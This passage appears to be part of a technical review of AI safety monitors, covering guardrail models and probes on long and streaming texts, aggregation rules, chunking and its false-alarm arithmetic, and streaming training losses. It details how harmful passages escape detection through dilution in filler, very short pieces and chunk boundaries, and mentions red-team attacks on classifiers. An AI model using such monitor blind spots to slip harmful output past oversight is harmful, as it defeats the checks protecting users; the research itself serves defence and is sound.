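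The documents mostly corrected false alarms on harmless questions that merely look suspicious. So Wikipedia text pushed verdicts towards "safe" whether or not that was right. She et al. suggest that guards may associate informative text with safe content, much as older hate-speech classifiers treated friendly words as evidence of a harmless post. This also fits the LongGuard results, where most guards passed more safe texts as the amount of filler increased.

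A single document caused most of the changes. GPT-OSS 20B, a general model used as a guard, changed 12.4% of its verdicts on answers when there was one document and 15.5% when there were eight. She et al. conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause. Simple dilution doesn't explain this well either, since eight documents dilute a question far more than one.

However, the number of changed verdicts can level off while the number of misses keeps growing. When Llama Guard 4 judged harmful questions alongside one document, 55.1% of its changed verdicts were for the worse, compared with 94.7% when there were ten documents. One possible explanation for both sets of results is that any encyclopaedic text quickly makes a guard more likely to answer "safe", while longer text gradually draws its attention away from the harm. Neither experiment separates these effects.

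The topic of the added text matters less. In LongGuard, filler on the same topic as the passage raised recall by 1.7 to 4.5 points over random filler. She and colleagues found that, for four of the five guards, related documents changed slightly more verdicts on answers than random documents did. The two studies measure different things, and both effects are small.

Simple fixes had limited success. More reasoning lowered the rate at which GPT-OSS 120B changed its verdicts on answers by only about 1.5 percentage points. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced the number of changed verdicts on answers for all five guards, but for four of them, a larger fraction of the remaining changes on questions were for the worse.

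### Other kinds of filler

Harmful passages don't usually appear alongside Wikipedia articles, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with real chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia. The table gives average recall for the six guards they had analysed in detail.

| Filler | 256 words | 2,048 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| Code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% |
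| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% |

Recall fell by 33 to 41 points when the filler was code or Chinese, compared with about 50 points for the same guards when it was English Wikipedia. The harmful passages may be easier to notice in those fillers because they look different from the surrounding text. Each figure in the table comes from only about 50 harmful passages, so the general decline is more reliable than the ranking of the fillers.

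The decline also appeared when Chen and colleagues padded longer responses, averaging roughly 700 to 800 words, from two other test sets. But all of these texts are artificial, and they acknowledge that naturally occurring ones would be a better test. Zhang and Wan (2026) also report in *RST-Guarder* that existing guards work on short outputs but get worse on long ones.

### A guard trained on long texts

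Guards do not have to perform poorly on long texts. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard with 8 billion parameters that the software company ServiceNow trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The team tested it on 282 texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, including conversations, incident reports and documents retrieved for a chatbot. About half contained harmful or manipulative content, which the team had inserted at different points while trying to keep the text coherent.

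AprielGuard can give a verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. On harmful content, it had 96% recall and a 1% false positive rate without reasoning, and 78% recall and no false positives with reasoning. On attempts to manipulate an AI system, recall was 98% without reasoning and 94% with it, but the false positive rate was 10% to 11%.

These results are much better than those of most guards in LongGuard, but the tests are not directly comparable. Kasundra and colleagues don't report what share of each text was harmful, and they ran no other guard on these texts. The same team built the guard and the test, so the inserted content may resemble the guard's training data. The test is also too small to establish a very low false positive rate, since even zero false positives on about 140 harmless texts would be consistent with a true rate of 2%.

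The team compared AprielGuard with other guards on a separate set of 4,326 records of AI agents at work, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Without reasoning, AprielGuard caught 77% of the harmful records with a 2% false positive rate. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 46% at the same false positive rate, and Llama Guard 3 caught 23% at 5%. One version of IBM's Granite Guardian caught 86% but also flagged 83% of the harmless records. Length may not be the main reason for these differences, because AprielGuard's training included agent records and many of the other guards were designed for ordinary conversations.

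Reasoning had no consistent effect on how well guards handled long texts. It lowered AprielGuard's recall on harmful content in both of its tests. In LongGuard, the three guards designed to reason before answering had recalls of 68.9%, 44.5% and 14.6% at 32,768 words. The highest of these was the best result of any guard, and the lowest was well below average.

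## Should a monitor average its scores, take the highest, or read in chunks?

Averaging scores can hide a short harmful passage in a long text, while taking the highest score risks false alarms, in line with the statistical model of sums and maxima. Most of the rules that do best on long texts average the scores within short windows and then take the highest average. Running a whole guardrail model on each chunk of a text is a similar approach. It recovers much of the lost recall, but the false positive rate rises with the number of chunks.

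### Five rules on one sequence

Suppose a probe gives the *n* tokens of a text the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. The main aggregation rules turn these into one number as follows:

- **Mean:** (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*.
- **Moving average with maximum:** start with *E*₀ = 0, compute *E*ⱼ = α*s*ⱼ + (1 − α)*E*ⱼ₋₁ at each token, and take the highest *E*ⱼ. With α = 0.5, the newest score has half the weight.
- **Attention weighting:** Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ = exp(*a*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*a*ₖ). The probe learns to compute *a*ⱼ, a second score that sets how much token *j* counts.
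- **Hard maximum:** the highest *s*ⱼ.
- **Maximum of rolling means:** average the scores in every run of *w* neighbouring tokens, and take the highest average.

The table shows the result of each rule for three texts. The first has 12 tokens with the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, where the four high scores are a harmful passage. The second is the same text with harmless tokens added until it has 1,200. The third, in the last column, is a harmless text of 12 tokens in which one word, perhaps the name of a poison in a safety notice, scores 6 and the rest score 0. The attention rule here uses *a*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ, and the rolling window is four tokens long.

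| Rule | Harmful passage in 12 tokens | Same passage in 1,200 tokens | Harmless text with one high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.33 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Moving average with maximum | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| Attention weighting | 3.86 | 0.62 | 5.84 |
| Hard maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.50 |

A threshold can separate the long harmful text from the harmless one only if the harmful text scores higher. It scores higher with both the moving average and the rolling means, and the gap is much wider with the rolling means. The hard maximum still picks up the harmful passage, but it scores a single alarming word higher.

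Attention weighting fails on the long text for the same reason that guardrail models do. In this example, 218 harmless tokens are enough to receive half of the total weight. A trained probe can learn larger differences between tokens, so it takes more harmless text to make the weighting fail.

A rolling mean dilutes a harmful passage when the window is longer than the passage. With a window of 16 tokens, the harmful passage would score only 1. The example also makes every rule that takes a maximum look better than it would on real text, because its harmless tokens all score exactly 0. Real scores vary, so the highest harmless score rises with the length of the text.

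The moving average comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers*, where Cunningham and colleagues tried to detect prompts seeking information about biological weapons. Their mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they trained, which needed about 0.6% of the main model's computation. When they trained a probe the same way but applied the moving average when using it, it performed between classifiers that needed 2% and 9% of that computation.

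### Prompts of nearly a million tokens

The largest test of these rules on long texts is the Gemini probe study by Kramár and colleagues, published in January 2026. It covers prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, not model outputs. The researchers trained most of their probes on about 3,200 short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts padded with open-source code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attack prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

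Their maximum rule uses several "heads", each of which scores the tokens in its own way. The probe adds up the highest score from each head. Their rolling-means probe takes an attention-weighted average over each window of 10 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
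| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Moving average with maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Maximum, 10 heads | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Rolling means with attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

On short prompts, all seven probes have fairly similar error rates. On long prompts, the mean and the attention probe miss nearly all the harmful prompts, while the 20-head maximum flags most harmless ones. Only the rolling-means probe and the attention probe trained on long prompts keep both kinds of error low.

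Kramár and colleagues' table shows that the attention probe missed 87.9% of the attacks and flagged none of the long harmless prompts. Yet they write that attention weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", which would mean too many false alarms. "Overtriggering" is probably a slip, since they also recommend the maximum because it prevents dilution, which would reduce misses.

The number of heads matters because the monitor adds together the highest score from each head. If harmless scores were independent and followed a standard normal distribution, the highest of 1,000 would average about 3.2 and the highest of 900,000 about 4.8. With 20 heads, lengthening a harmless text from 1,000 to 900,000 tokens would therefore raise the total by about 32, while the total's standard deviation at 1,000 tokens would be only about 1.6. Real scores are correlated, so the true effect is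 smaller, but it would explain why 20 heads did so much worse than 10.

#### Was the rule wrong, or only the threshold?

Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on short prompts and used it for all lengths, so part of the 82.1% may come from a threshold far too low for long texts. When they weighted misses a fifth as heavily, which led to higher thresholds, the 20-head maximum flagged 23.4% of the long harmless prompts and missed only 0.9% of the attacks. A fairer comparison of the rules would set a separate threshold on long harmless prompts, but the study didn't do this.

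Small differences in the table mean little. Nearly all the miss rates on long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests there were 231 such prompts. If so, the rolling-means probe missed seven of them and the moving average missed four. The study used 812 long harmless prompts, so its false positive rates are somewhat more precise.

#### Training on long texts instead

The last row of the table shows that the attention probe can handle long prompts if it is trained on them. Adding long prompts raised the training cost by a factor of 22. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the team had to build a system to move them in and out.

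Across all the test sets, short and long, this probe had a weighted error of 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the rolling-means probe. The weighting counts false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. Changing the aggregation rule worked nearly as well as training on long texts and used a small fraction of the resources.

Kramár and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs step by step. It started from an attention probe and produced a rule based on the highest and lowest values in the text, with a weighted error of 2.53%. The feedback that guided its search included some long prompts, so the result does not show what it could have learned from short texts alone.

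Prompted language models also missed some of the long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.4% and the smaller Flash-Lite 55.4%. All three flagged fewer than 1% of the long harmless prompts.

The test suits rules that take a maximum, because each attack prompt contains one request in one place. The request is also written in ordinary language and surrounded by computer code, which may make it stand out. The test doesn't measure how the rules compare when many slightly suspicious passages are spread through a text, a case where, in theory, the mean should work better.

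### Does the best rule depend on the data?

A rule can also average the highest-scoring windows instead of taking only the top one. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that rules close to the maximum react to isolated technical terms, which are common in harmless scientific conversations. They average the scores in every 16-token window and train the probe on the mean of the eight highest windows. They also penalise the probe for uneven window scores in harmless conversations. They test it on whole exchanges, including both prompt and response.

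Performance is measured from 0 to 100, where higher is better, using a version of the area under the curve that gives more weight to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. On chemical weapons, probes on Llama 3.1 scored 70.1 with the rolling-means rule from the Gemini study, 78.9 with a softer maximum over windows, 81.0 with the eight highest windows, and 81.7 with the eight highest windows plus the penalty. Repeated runs of the eight-window rule varied by about 2.8 points, so its lead over the softer maximum is uncertain for this model. The four rules ranked in the same order on the other two models.

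The eight highest-scoring windows can all score highly because of a single word, since the windows move forward one token at a time and a word appears in up to 16 of them. Averaging inside each window is what reduces that word's effect. He and colleagues use the eight-window rule only in training, and the finished probe smooths its window scores with a moving average instead, so the improvement must come from what the probe learns.

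The ranking of the rules changes between datasets. On one biology test with Gemma 2, the rolling-means rule scored 97.2 and the eight-window method scored 95.2. On a harder set of biology conversations with Llama 3.1, the rolling-means rule scored only 19.6, while the eight-window method scored 68.3.

Length may explain some of this, because a short text has little dilution for a window to correct. The exchanges about weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens. He and colleagues also tested three models on six sets of general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens. In 15 of these 18 comparisons, the best rule was the mean or a weighted average over the whole text.

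Changing the rule after training a probe can make it less accurate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied probes fitted to the last token of a text to every token and kept the maximum score. This was worse in all six cases, by up to 0.10 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the Gemini study, an attention probe that was switched to the maximum after training flagged 44.0% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 7.8% for a 10-head probe trained with the maximum. However, switching to a moving average worked fairly well for probes trained on the mean.

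There is still little evidence about long outputs. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) applies the mean, the last token, attention and rolling means to prompts and responses together, but it truncates the text at 1,536 tokens. At that length, a 30-token harmful sentence still makes up about 2% of the text.

### Chunks, sharper attention and routing

A guardrail model combines evidence inside the network, so an operator can't simply replace its aggregation rule. The operator can instead give the model less text at a time or change how it distributes its attention. Chen and colleagues tested both approaches in LongGuard without retraining any guards.

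Chunked detection flags a text if the guard classifies any of its chunks as unsafe. A chunk has less filler than the full text, so a harmful passage makes up a larger share of the chunk that contains it.

Their second method, attention-head sharpening, changes the softmax formula in the small group of attention heads that respond most to harmful passages:

weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / τ), with τ below 1.

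Dividing the scores by a τ below 1 widens the differences between them. In the earlier example, each of the 100 tokens in a harmful passage scored 3 points higher than the 40,000 filler tokens, and the passage received 4.8% of the attention. With τ = 0.5, the lead becomes 6 points and the passage receives about 50%. Unlike the amplification experiment described earlier, this method doesn't require knowing where the passage is.

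Too much sharpening can also worsen detection, because it favours high-scoring tokens whether or not they are harmful. When Chen and colleagues applied τ = 0.1 to 10% of the heads, the average F1 score on 256-word texts fell from 82.7 to 79.0.

The best settings depend on the length of the text. Chunks of 128 words did best on texts of 512 to 16,384 words, and chunks of 256 words did best at 32,768. On texts of 256 words, not chunking was better than any chunk size. Chen and colleagues therefore built a routing table for each guard that lists the best setting for each length, separately for prompts and responses. The guard first classifies the whole text, and an "unsafe" verdict is final. Otherwise, the system looks up the setting and runs the guard again, unless the table entry is to keep the first verdict.

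The table shows each guard's average gain with routing over five sets of tests. Three of the sets contain both safe and unsafe texts and use F1 scores. The other two contain only attack prompts and use recall.

| Guardrail | Gain from chunking (points) | Gain from sharpening (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Guard V3 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
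| YuFeng-XGuard | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| PolyGuard | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Mean of the six | +21.8 | +12.6 |

Chunking did not help PolyGuard and helped Qwen3Guard-Gen very little. These were already the two strongest of the six guards on long texts. On the two sets of long responses, chunking left Qwen3Guard-Gen's scores unchanged and lowered PolyGuard's by 0.5 and 2.2 points. An operator whose guard already performs well on long outputs therefore has little reason to chunk them, at least up to the 16,384-word length tested in those sets.

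Some of the larger gains from chunking come from repairing unreadable answers. In one set of attack prompts, the software couldn't parse 88.1% of YuFeng-XGuard's outputs because the guard imitated examples in the prompt instead of giving a verdict. Chunking raised its recall on that set from 10.6% to 100%. That improvement is useful to an operator, but it isn't evidence about dilution.

Chunking with one fixed setting produced most of the improvement. The average score over the five sets was 61.8 for the original guards, 82.2 with fixed chunking and 83.6 with the full system, which includes routing. Routing helped most on one of the long-response sets, where using separate settings for prompts and responses added 2.7 points.

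Chunking also helped with other kinds of filler. It raised the average F1 score from 47.0 to 71.0 in chatbot conversations, from 67.9 to 80.0 in code and from 57.4 to 74.1 in Chinese text.

The routed chunking system processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single reading for the shortest texts and 2.9 times as many for the longest. Sharpening used 1.5 to 1.8 times as much compute as a single reading. Chunking works with any guard, but sharpening needs access to the guard's attention mechanism, so operators can't use it with guards they can only reach through another company's service.

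### How false alarms grow with the number of chunks

If a system flags a text whenever any chunk is unsafe, each harmless chunk is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose the guard wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent. A harmless text of *N* chunks then has a false positive rate of

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

If a guard reads a harmless text in 64 chunks and has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it has a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of flagging at least one, assuming the errors are independent. To keep the rate for the whole text at 1%, the guard could flag only about one harmless chunk in 6,400.

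A stricter threshold for each chunk also lowers recall. The last column of the table assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width and that a text has one harmful chunk. It also assumes that the guard would catch that chunk 95% of the time at a 1% false positive rate.

| Chunks | False positive rate for the text, at 1% per chunk | Rate per chunk that keeps the text at 1% | Chance of catching the harmful chunk at that rate |
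|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 95% |
| 8 | 8% | 0.13% | 83% |
| 64 | 47% | 0.016% | 64% |
| 512 | 99% | 0.002% | 44% |

Errors within a real text are correlated, as in the harmless article about poisons. At the same average rate per chunk, the false alarms would therefore fall in fewer texts, and fewer than 47% would be flagged. Those texts would mostly be on sensitive subjects, and people who write about these subjects would have trouble every time.

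#### What LongGuard found

Chen and colleagues measured the false positive rate for each chunk size, averaged over the six guards. The number of chunks is in brackets.

| Words in the text | 64-word chunks | 128-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 21.8% (4) | 17.8% (2) | 14.2% (1) | 14.2% (1) |
| 4,096 | 44.3% (64) | 35.2% (32) | 27.8% (16) | 22.2% (8) |
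| 16,384 | 64.2% (256) | 48.9% (128) | 39.1% (64) | 29.7% (32) |
| 32,768 | 75.5% (512) | 57.7% (256) | 45.4% (128) | 34.9% (64) |

These guards flagged 35% to 44% of safe texts with 64 chunks. That is close to the 47% in the calculation only by coincidence, because the guards already flagged 14.2% of safe texts with a single chunk. If they flagged each chunk independently at that rate, they would flag practically every text of 64 chunks.

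The false positive rates grew more slowly because most of the chunks were pure filler. The short safe passages came from safety benchmarks, which include many harmless requests that look suspicious, while the filler was ordinary Wikipedia text. The growth with length implies a false positive rate of very roughly 0.2% to 0.4% for each added chunk of filler. The rate would probably be higher in real traffic, because the filler had already passed a strict filter.

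Routing avoids the worst combinations of small chunks and long texts, but the average false positive rate in the main test still rose from 16.9% to 29.4% with chunking and to 21.9% with sharpening. Chen and colleagues call the increase from chunking a controlled trade-off. All three rates are far too high for a service that can accept at most 1%.

On the long responses, chunking raised the false positive rate from 26.3% to 31.5% in one set and lowered it from 24.9% to 23.7% in the other. Sharpening lowered it in both. These drops are surprising because the routing system never overturns an "unsafe" verdict. They probably occurred because the study counts an unparseable answer to a safe text as a false positive, and a second run often produced a readable "safe".

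#### How much of the gain is real?

A guard that flags more of everything will have higher recall, so a fair comparison requires equal false positive rates. Chen and colleagues don't report such a comparison, but their averages allow a rough estimate. In the main test, chunking raised recall from about 55% to about 85%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the original guards could have reached about 70% just by lowering their thresholds until they flagged 29.4% of safe texts, as the chunked guards did. On that estimate, about half of the gain comes from telling safe and unsafe texts apart better, and the other half from flagging more texts.

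An operator can limit false alarms by giving long texts a higher threshold. This requires a score from the guard, not just a verdict, but the difference between its scores for "unsafe" and "safe" is enough. The operator runs the chunked system on a few thousand harmless texts of similar length, records the highest chunk score in each, and sets the threshold so that only 1% of those scores exceed it. This accounts for correlation between chunks and avoids having to estimate a per-chunk false-alarm rate of one in 6,400 directly.

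A monitor can also require two unsafe chunks before it flags a text. For a text with 64 independent chunks, each with a 1% false positive rate, this cuts the overall false positive rate from 47% to about 13%. But it also misses most texts in which all the harm is in one chunk, which is the case that chunking handles best.

Checking flagged chunks with a stronger model loses less recall. The model can read each chunk with the text around it and clear the false alarms. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either alone, although the error bars overlapped widely.

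### Where the cuts fall

A chunk boundary can cut a harmful passage in two. If a passage of *L* words falls at a random place in a text split into *W*-word chunks, the chance of a cut is (*L* − 1)/*W*, as long as the passage is no longer than a chunk. For a 20-word sentence, this is about 15% with 128-word chunks and 4% with 512-word chunks. For a 60-word passage, it is about 46% and 12%. Smaller chunks reduce dilution but cut more passages.

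A monitor can often recognise an insult or a threat even when a chunk boundary cuts it in two, because one of the chunks still contains at least half of it. The cut matters more when the two halves depend on each other, as when the first names a substance and the second gives only a quantity.

Overlapping chunks ensure that a short passage fits completely inside at least one chunk. If a new chunk of *W* words starts every *S* words, this holds for any passage of up to *W* − *S* + 1 words. With 128-word chunks that start every 64 words, the limit is 65 words. Overlap also nearly doubles the number of chunks. A text of 8,192 words has 127 of them instead of 64, and with a 1% false positive rate per chunk, the rate for the whole text would be between 47% and 72%, depending on how often the guard makes the same mistake on two chunks that share half their words.

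*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard for prompts, recommends reading long inputs in windows that overlap by half. With windows of 4,096 tokens, a prompt of 10,000 tokens needs about four passes through the model instead of one. The extra passes add delay, so the developers intend this method mainly for background monitoring. They report no false positive rates for it. They trained the guard on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, so harmful content could still be somewhat diluted in a window of 4,096.

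The developers say that overlapping windows catch harmful requests whose parts are spread across a text so that each region looks safe on its own. This can work only if one window contains enough of the parts to reveal the harm.

Cutting between sentences or paragraphs keeps each sentence whole, but a chunk can still lose the context that gives it meaning, which causes both false alarms and misses. If a boundary separated the film review's false lead about the gardener from the sentence that corrects it, the monitor would flag a harmless review. In a chatbot's answer, a list of steps may look harmless in a chunk that doesn't include the user's question. An exchange classifier can avoid that by attaching the prompt to every chunk, but this takes more computation and may dilute the chunk again if the prompt is long.

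No practical overlap helps with the two remarks about the left-handed gardener, which are about 2,000 words apart.

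## Can a monitor judge a text that is still being written?

Monitors that judge an answer while the model is writing it usually score within three F1 points of guards that read the finished answer. Most of this evidence comes from answers that are harmful almost from the first word, so there is less evidence about answers that turn harmful late.

### Why monitors don't wait for the end

Chatbots show their answers as the model generates them. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured 48 milliseconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 48 seconds. If the monitor needs the finished answer, the user either reads any harmful text before the verdict arrives or waits 48 seconds for the first word.

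A streaming monitor scores text as it arrives, which also takes less computation than running an ordinary guard repeatedly. A guard that rereads the whole answer after every 32 new tokens processes 16,896 tokens for a 1,024-token answer, or 16.5 times the answer's length. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) simulates this procedure and compares it with a streaming guard that scores each token once. The streaming guard's running time grew almost in proportion to the answer's length, while the rereading guard's grew much faster.

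The start of an answer is often ambiguous, which makes it hard to judge. If a film review says "the murderer turns out to be", the next words could be a name or "someone this review will not reveal". Lenin and colleagues point out that streaming adds two kinds of error. A monitor can stop an answer that would have stayed safe, or it can stop an answer after the user has read the harmful part. Neither is easy to undo, because the user can't unread the text and, as Sharma and colleagues note, the system can't retract a decision to stop. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes both missed attacks and false alarms on sensitive but harmless answers to the text the monitor hasn't seen yet.

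A short buffer makes the choice less severe. If the system holds back the latest 20 tokens, the text in the example above starts to appear about one second late, and the user sees nothing harmful as long as the monitor reacts within 20 tokens. Lenin and colleagues recommend a buffer for the most serious kinds of harm. *SentGuard* releases text one checked sentence at a time, on the grounds that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable verdicts. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each token before releasing it.

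The software around the monitor also has to stop the text in time. When Sharma and colleagues paid people to attack their system, a bug let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Because of this bug, one tester seemed to have found a method that worked on every question.

### What a label for the whole text leaves out

Labels for whole texts make harm hard to locate, and they also cause a problem in streaming. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier learns to predict the whole text's label at every token, even in the harmless opening of a text that later turns harmful.

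Suppose two film reviews share the same opening about the camera work. One of them then names the murderer, and the other never does. At each token of the shared opening, the classifier sees identical text with the label "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other. If it predicts a probability *p* of harm, its average loss under the standard cross-entropy formula is

−½ ln *p* − ½ ln(1 − *p*),

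which is lowest at *p* = 0.5. As a forecast, 50% is correct, because half of the reviews with this opening do contain a spoiler. As a reason to stop the text it is wrong, because nothing harmful has appeared yet.

Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this by using the highest probability so far as the prediction. Training then heavily penalizes a high score early in a harmless text, because the prediction cannot fall later in the text. But only the highest-scoring token receives a training signal, which can make training unstable, so they started with the ordinary prediction at each token and gradually shifted to the highest so far.

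### Averaging the scores and weighting the loss

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach to training a probe. The probe gives each token *t* a logit *z*ₜ, a score that the sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)) converts into a probability of harm. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a negative logit means a probability below 50%.

During training they average the logits over the latest *M* = 16 tokens:

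*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

This prevents a single odd token from triggering a flag. They then compute a loss at each position and weight it towards the positions that look most harmful:

loss = Σₜ *w*ₜ × CE(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), where *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z̄*ⱼ / τ).

Here *y* is the label of the whole exchange, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is −ln *p* for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. The temperature τ controls how much the loss focuses on the highest scores. Only the highest-scoring position counts when τ is very small, and all positions count equally when it is very large. Cunningham and colleagues use τ = 1.

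In the example of the two reviews, the probe can now give the shared opening a low score while barely increasing the loss. The low score has almost no weight in the harmful review, where the sentence that names the murderer dominates the loss. In the harmless review, the low score is correct.

The table shows the effect on two invented texts of 100 positions each. The averaged logit is −4 at positions the probe scores as harmless and 3 at positions it scores as harmful.

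| Text | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: 90 positions at −4, then 10 at 3 | 3.62 | 0.08 |
| Harmless: 99 positions at −4, one at 3 | 0.05 | 2.80 |

The probe scores the first text correctly, but equal weights penalize it for the 90 harmless positions. In the second text it makes one false alarm, which equal weights barely penalize. The heavy penalty is appropriate because a streaming monitor would have cut off the answer at that point. Weighting by the logit's absolute value would not work, because it would again penalize confident "harmless" scores before the harm begins.

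When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window, so only one number has to be stored per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. Cunningham and colleagues did not try the moving average in training.

#### The ablation

They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At their usual setting, which refuses 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe let the most attacks through when it used neither averaging nor weighting, fewer when it used either one, and the fewest when it used both. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe, which reads every layer of the model. It also outperformed probes trained with the running maximum, including the gradual version that Sharma and colleagues used. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much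 shorter or longer windows did worse.

The test counts an attack as stopped if the probe flags the exchange at any point, even at the last sentence, when the user may already have read the rest. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate the attacks' success. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Harm in very short pieces

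Like any rolling mean, the 16-token average dilutes harmful pieces shorter than its window. Cunningham and colleagues don't test such pieces, so the size of the effect has to be inferred from the formula.

Suppose harmless tokens have a logit of −4 and harmful ones a logit of 8. A 16-token window then needs at least six harmful tokens for its average to rise above 0. A window containing one piece of three harmful tokens has an average of −1.75. If the pieces are far enough apart that no window contains tokens from two of them, the average never goes higher, however many pieces the text contains.

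The real effect is probably smaller, for two reasons. The probe reads the activations of a model that has processed all the earlier text, so tokens after a harmful piece may also score higher than usual. A moving average also gives the newest tokens more weight than a flat window does, though neither of these guarantees detection.

Lenin and colleagues make a related argument that a harmful answer can be too short for a rule that needs a long run of high scores. If someone asks a chatbot who the murderer is and it replies "The gardener", the whole spoiler is only a few tokens long. Benchmarks rarely reveal this problem because they contain few such answers. Their English guard therefore flags an answer if one token's probability of harm is at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row reach 0.70. Their multilingual guard needs three consecutive tokens at 0.675 or above, so it can't flag a harmful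 answer of one or two tokens.

### A probe first, then a larger classifier

In the combined system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on live traffic, the larger classifier is based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For the exchanges that the probe escalates to it, the final score is

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

The probe's threshold can be low because exceeding it only sends an exchange for closer examination. About 5.5% of traffic was escalated and 0.05% was ultimately flagged, so the system would have refused roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges.

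The table compares this system with three earlier ones. Computing cost is relative to the oldest.

| System | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

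The new system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and 8 times less than the earlier two-stage system. Most of the reduction from the two-stage system comes from using the probe instead of the small classifier, which accounted for about 77% of that system's compute. The share of escalated traffic also fell, from about 10% to 5.5%. Multiplying 27.8% by 0.23 and 0.55 to reflect these two changes gives the reported 3.5%.

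Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the refusal rates are not false positive rates. The rates also come from different periods and models, so the small differences between the last three systems mean little.

Combining the scores also improves detection. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, so one often catches what the other misses. This helps only with exchanges that the probe escalates, because the classifier doesn't run on the rest. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing and about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness, defined as a method that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

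### Training on labels for every token

Developers can label each token instead of designing a loss that works with one label per text. Labeling by hand is expensive, so they have looked for ways to automate it.

#### The Streaming Content Monitor

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and answers. A language model split each answer into sentences and labelled each sentence. In the harmful sentences, the researchers labelled content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and all other words as harmless. This is crude, since the word "kitchen" in a threat would count as harmful. But monitors trained on these labels had a macro-F1 of 97.9, compared with 95.4 for monitors trained with every token given the label of its whole answer. Two more elaborate labelling methods did worse than both.

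The Streaming Content Monitor is trained to score each token for harm and to score the whole answer from its last token. An extra term in the loss penalises it for labelling an answer harmful when none of the tokens scores as harmful. In use, it relies only on the token scores and stops the text once it has counted *k* harmful tokens. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% and lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. The main results use *k* = 4.

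The table gives the macro-F1 for three sizes of the same base model, Qwen2.5. The ordinary classifier learned only from finished answers.

| Parameters | Ordinary classifier, finished answer | Ordinary classifier, at every token | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
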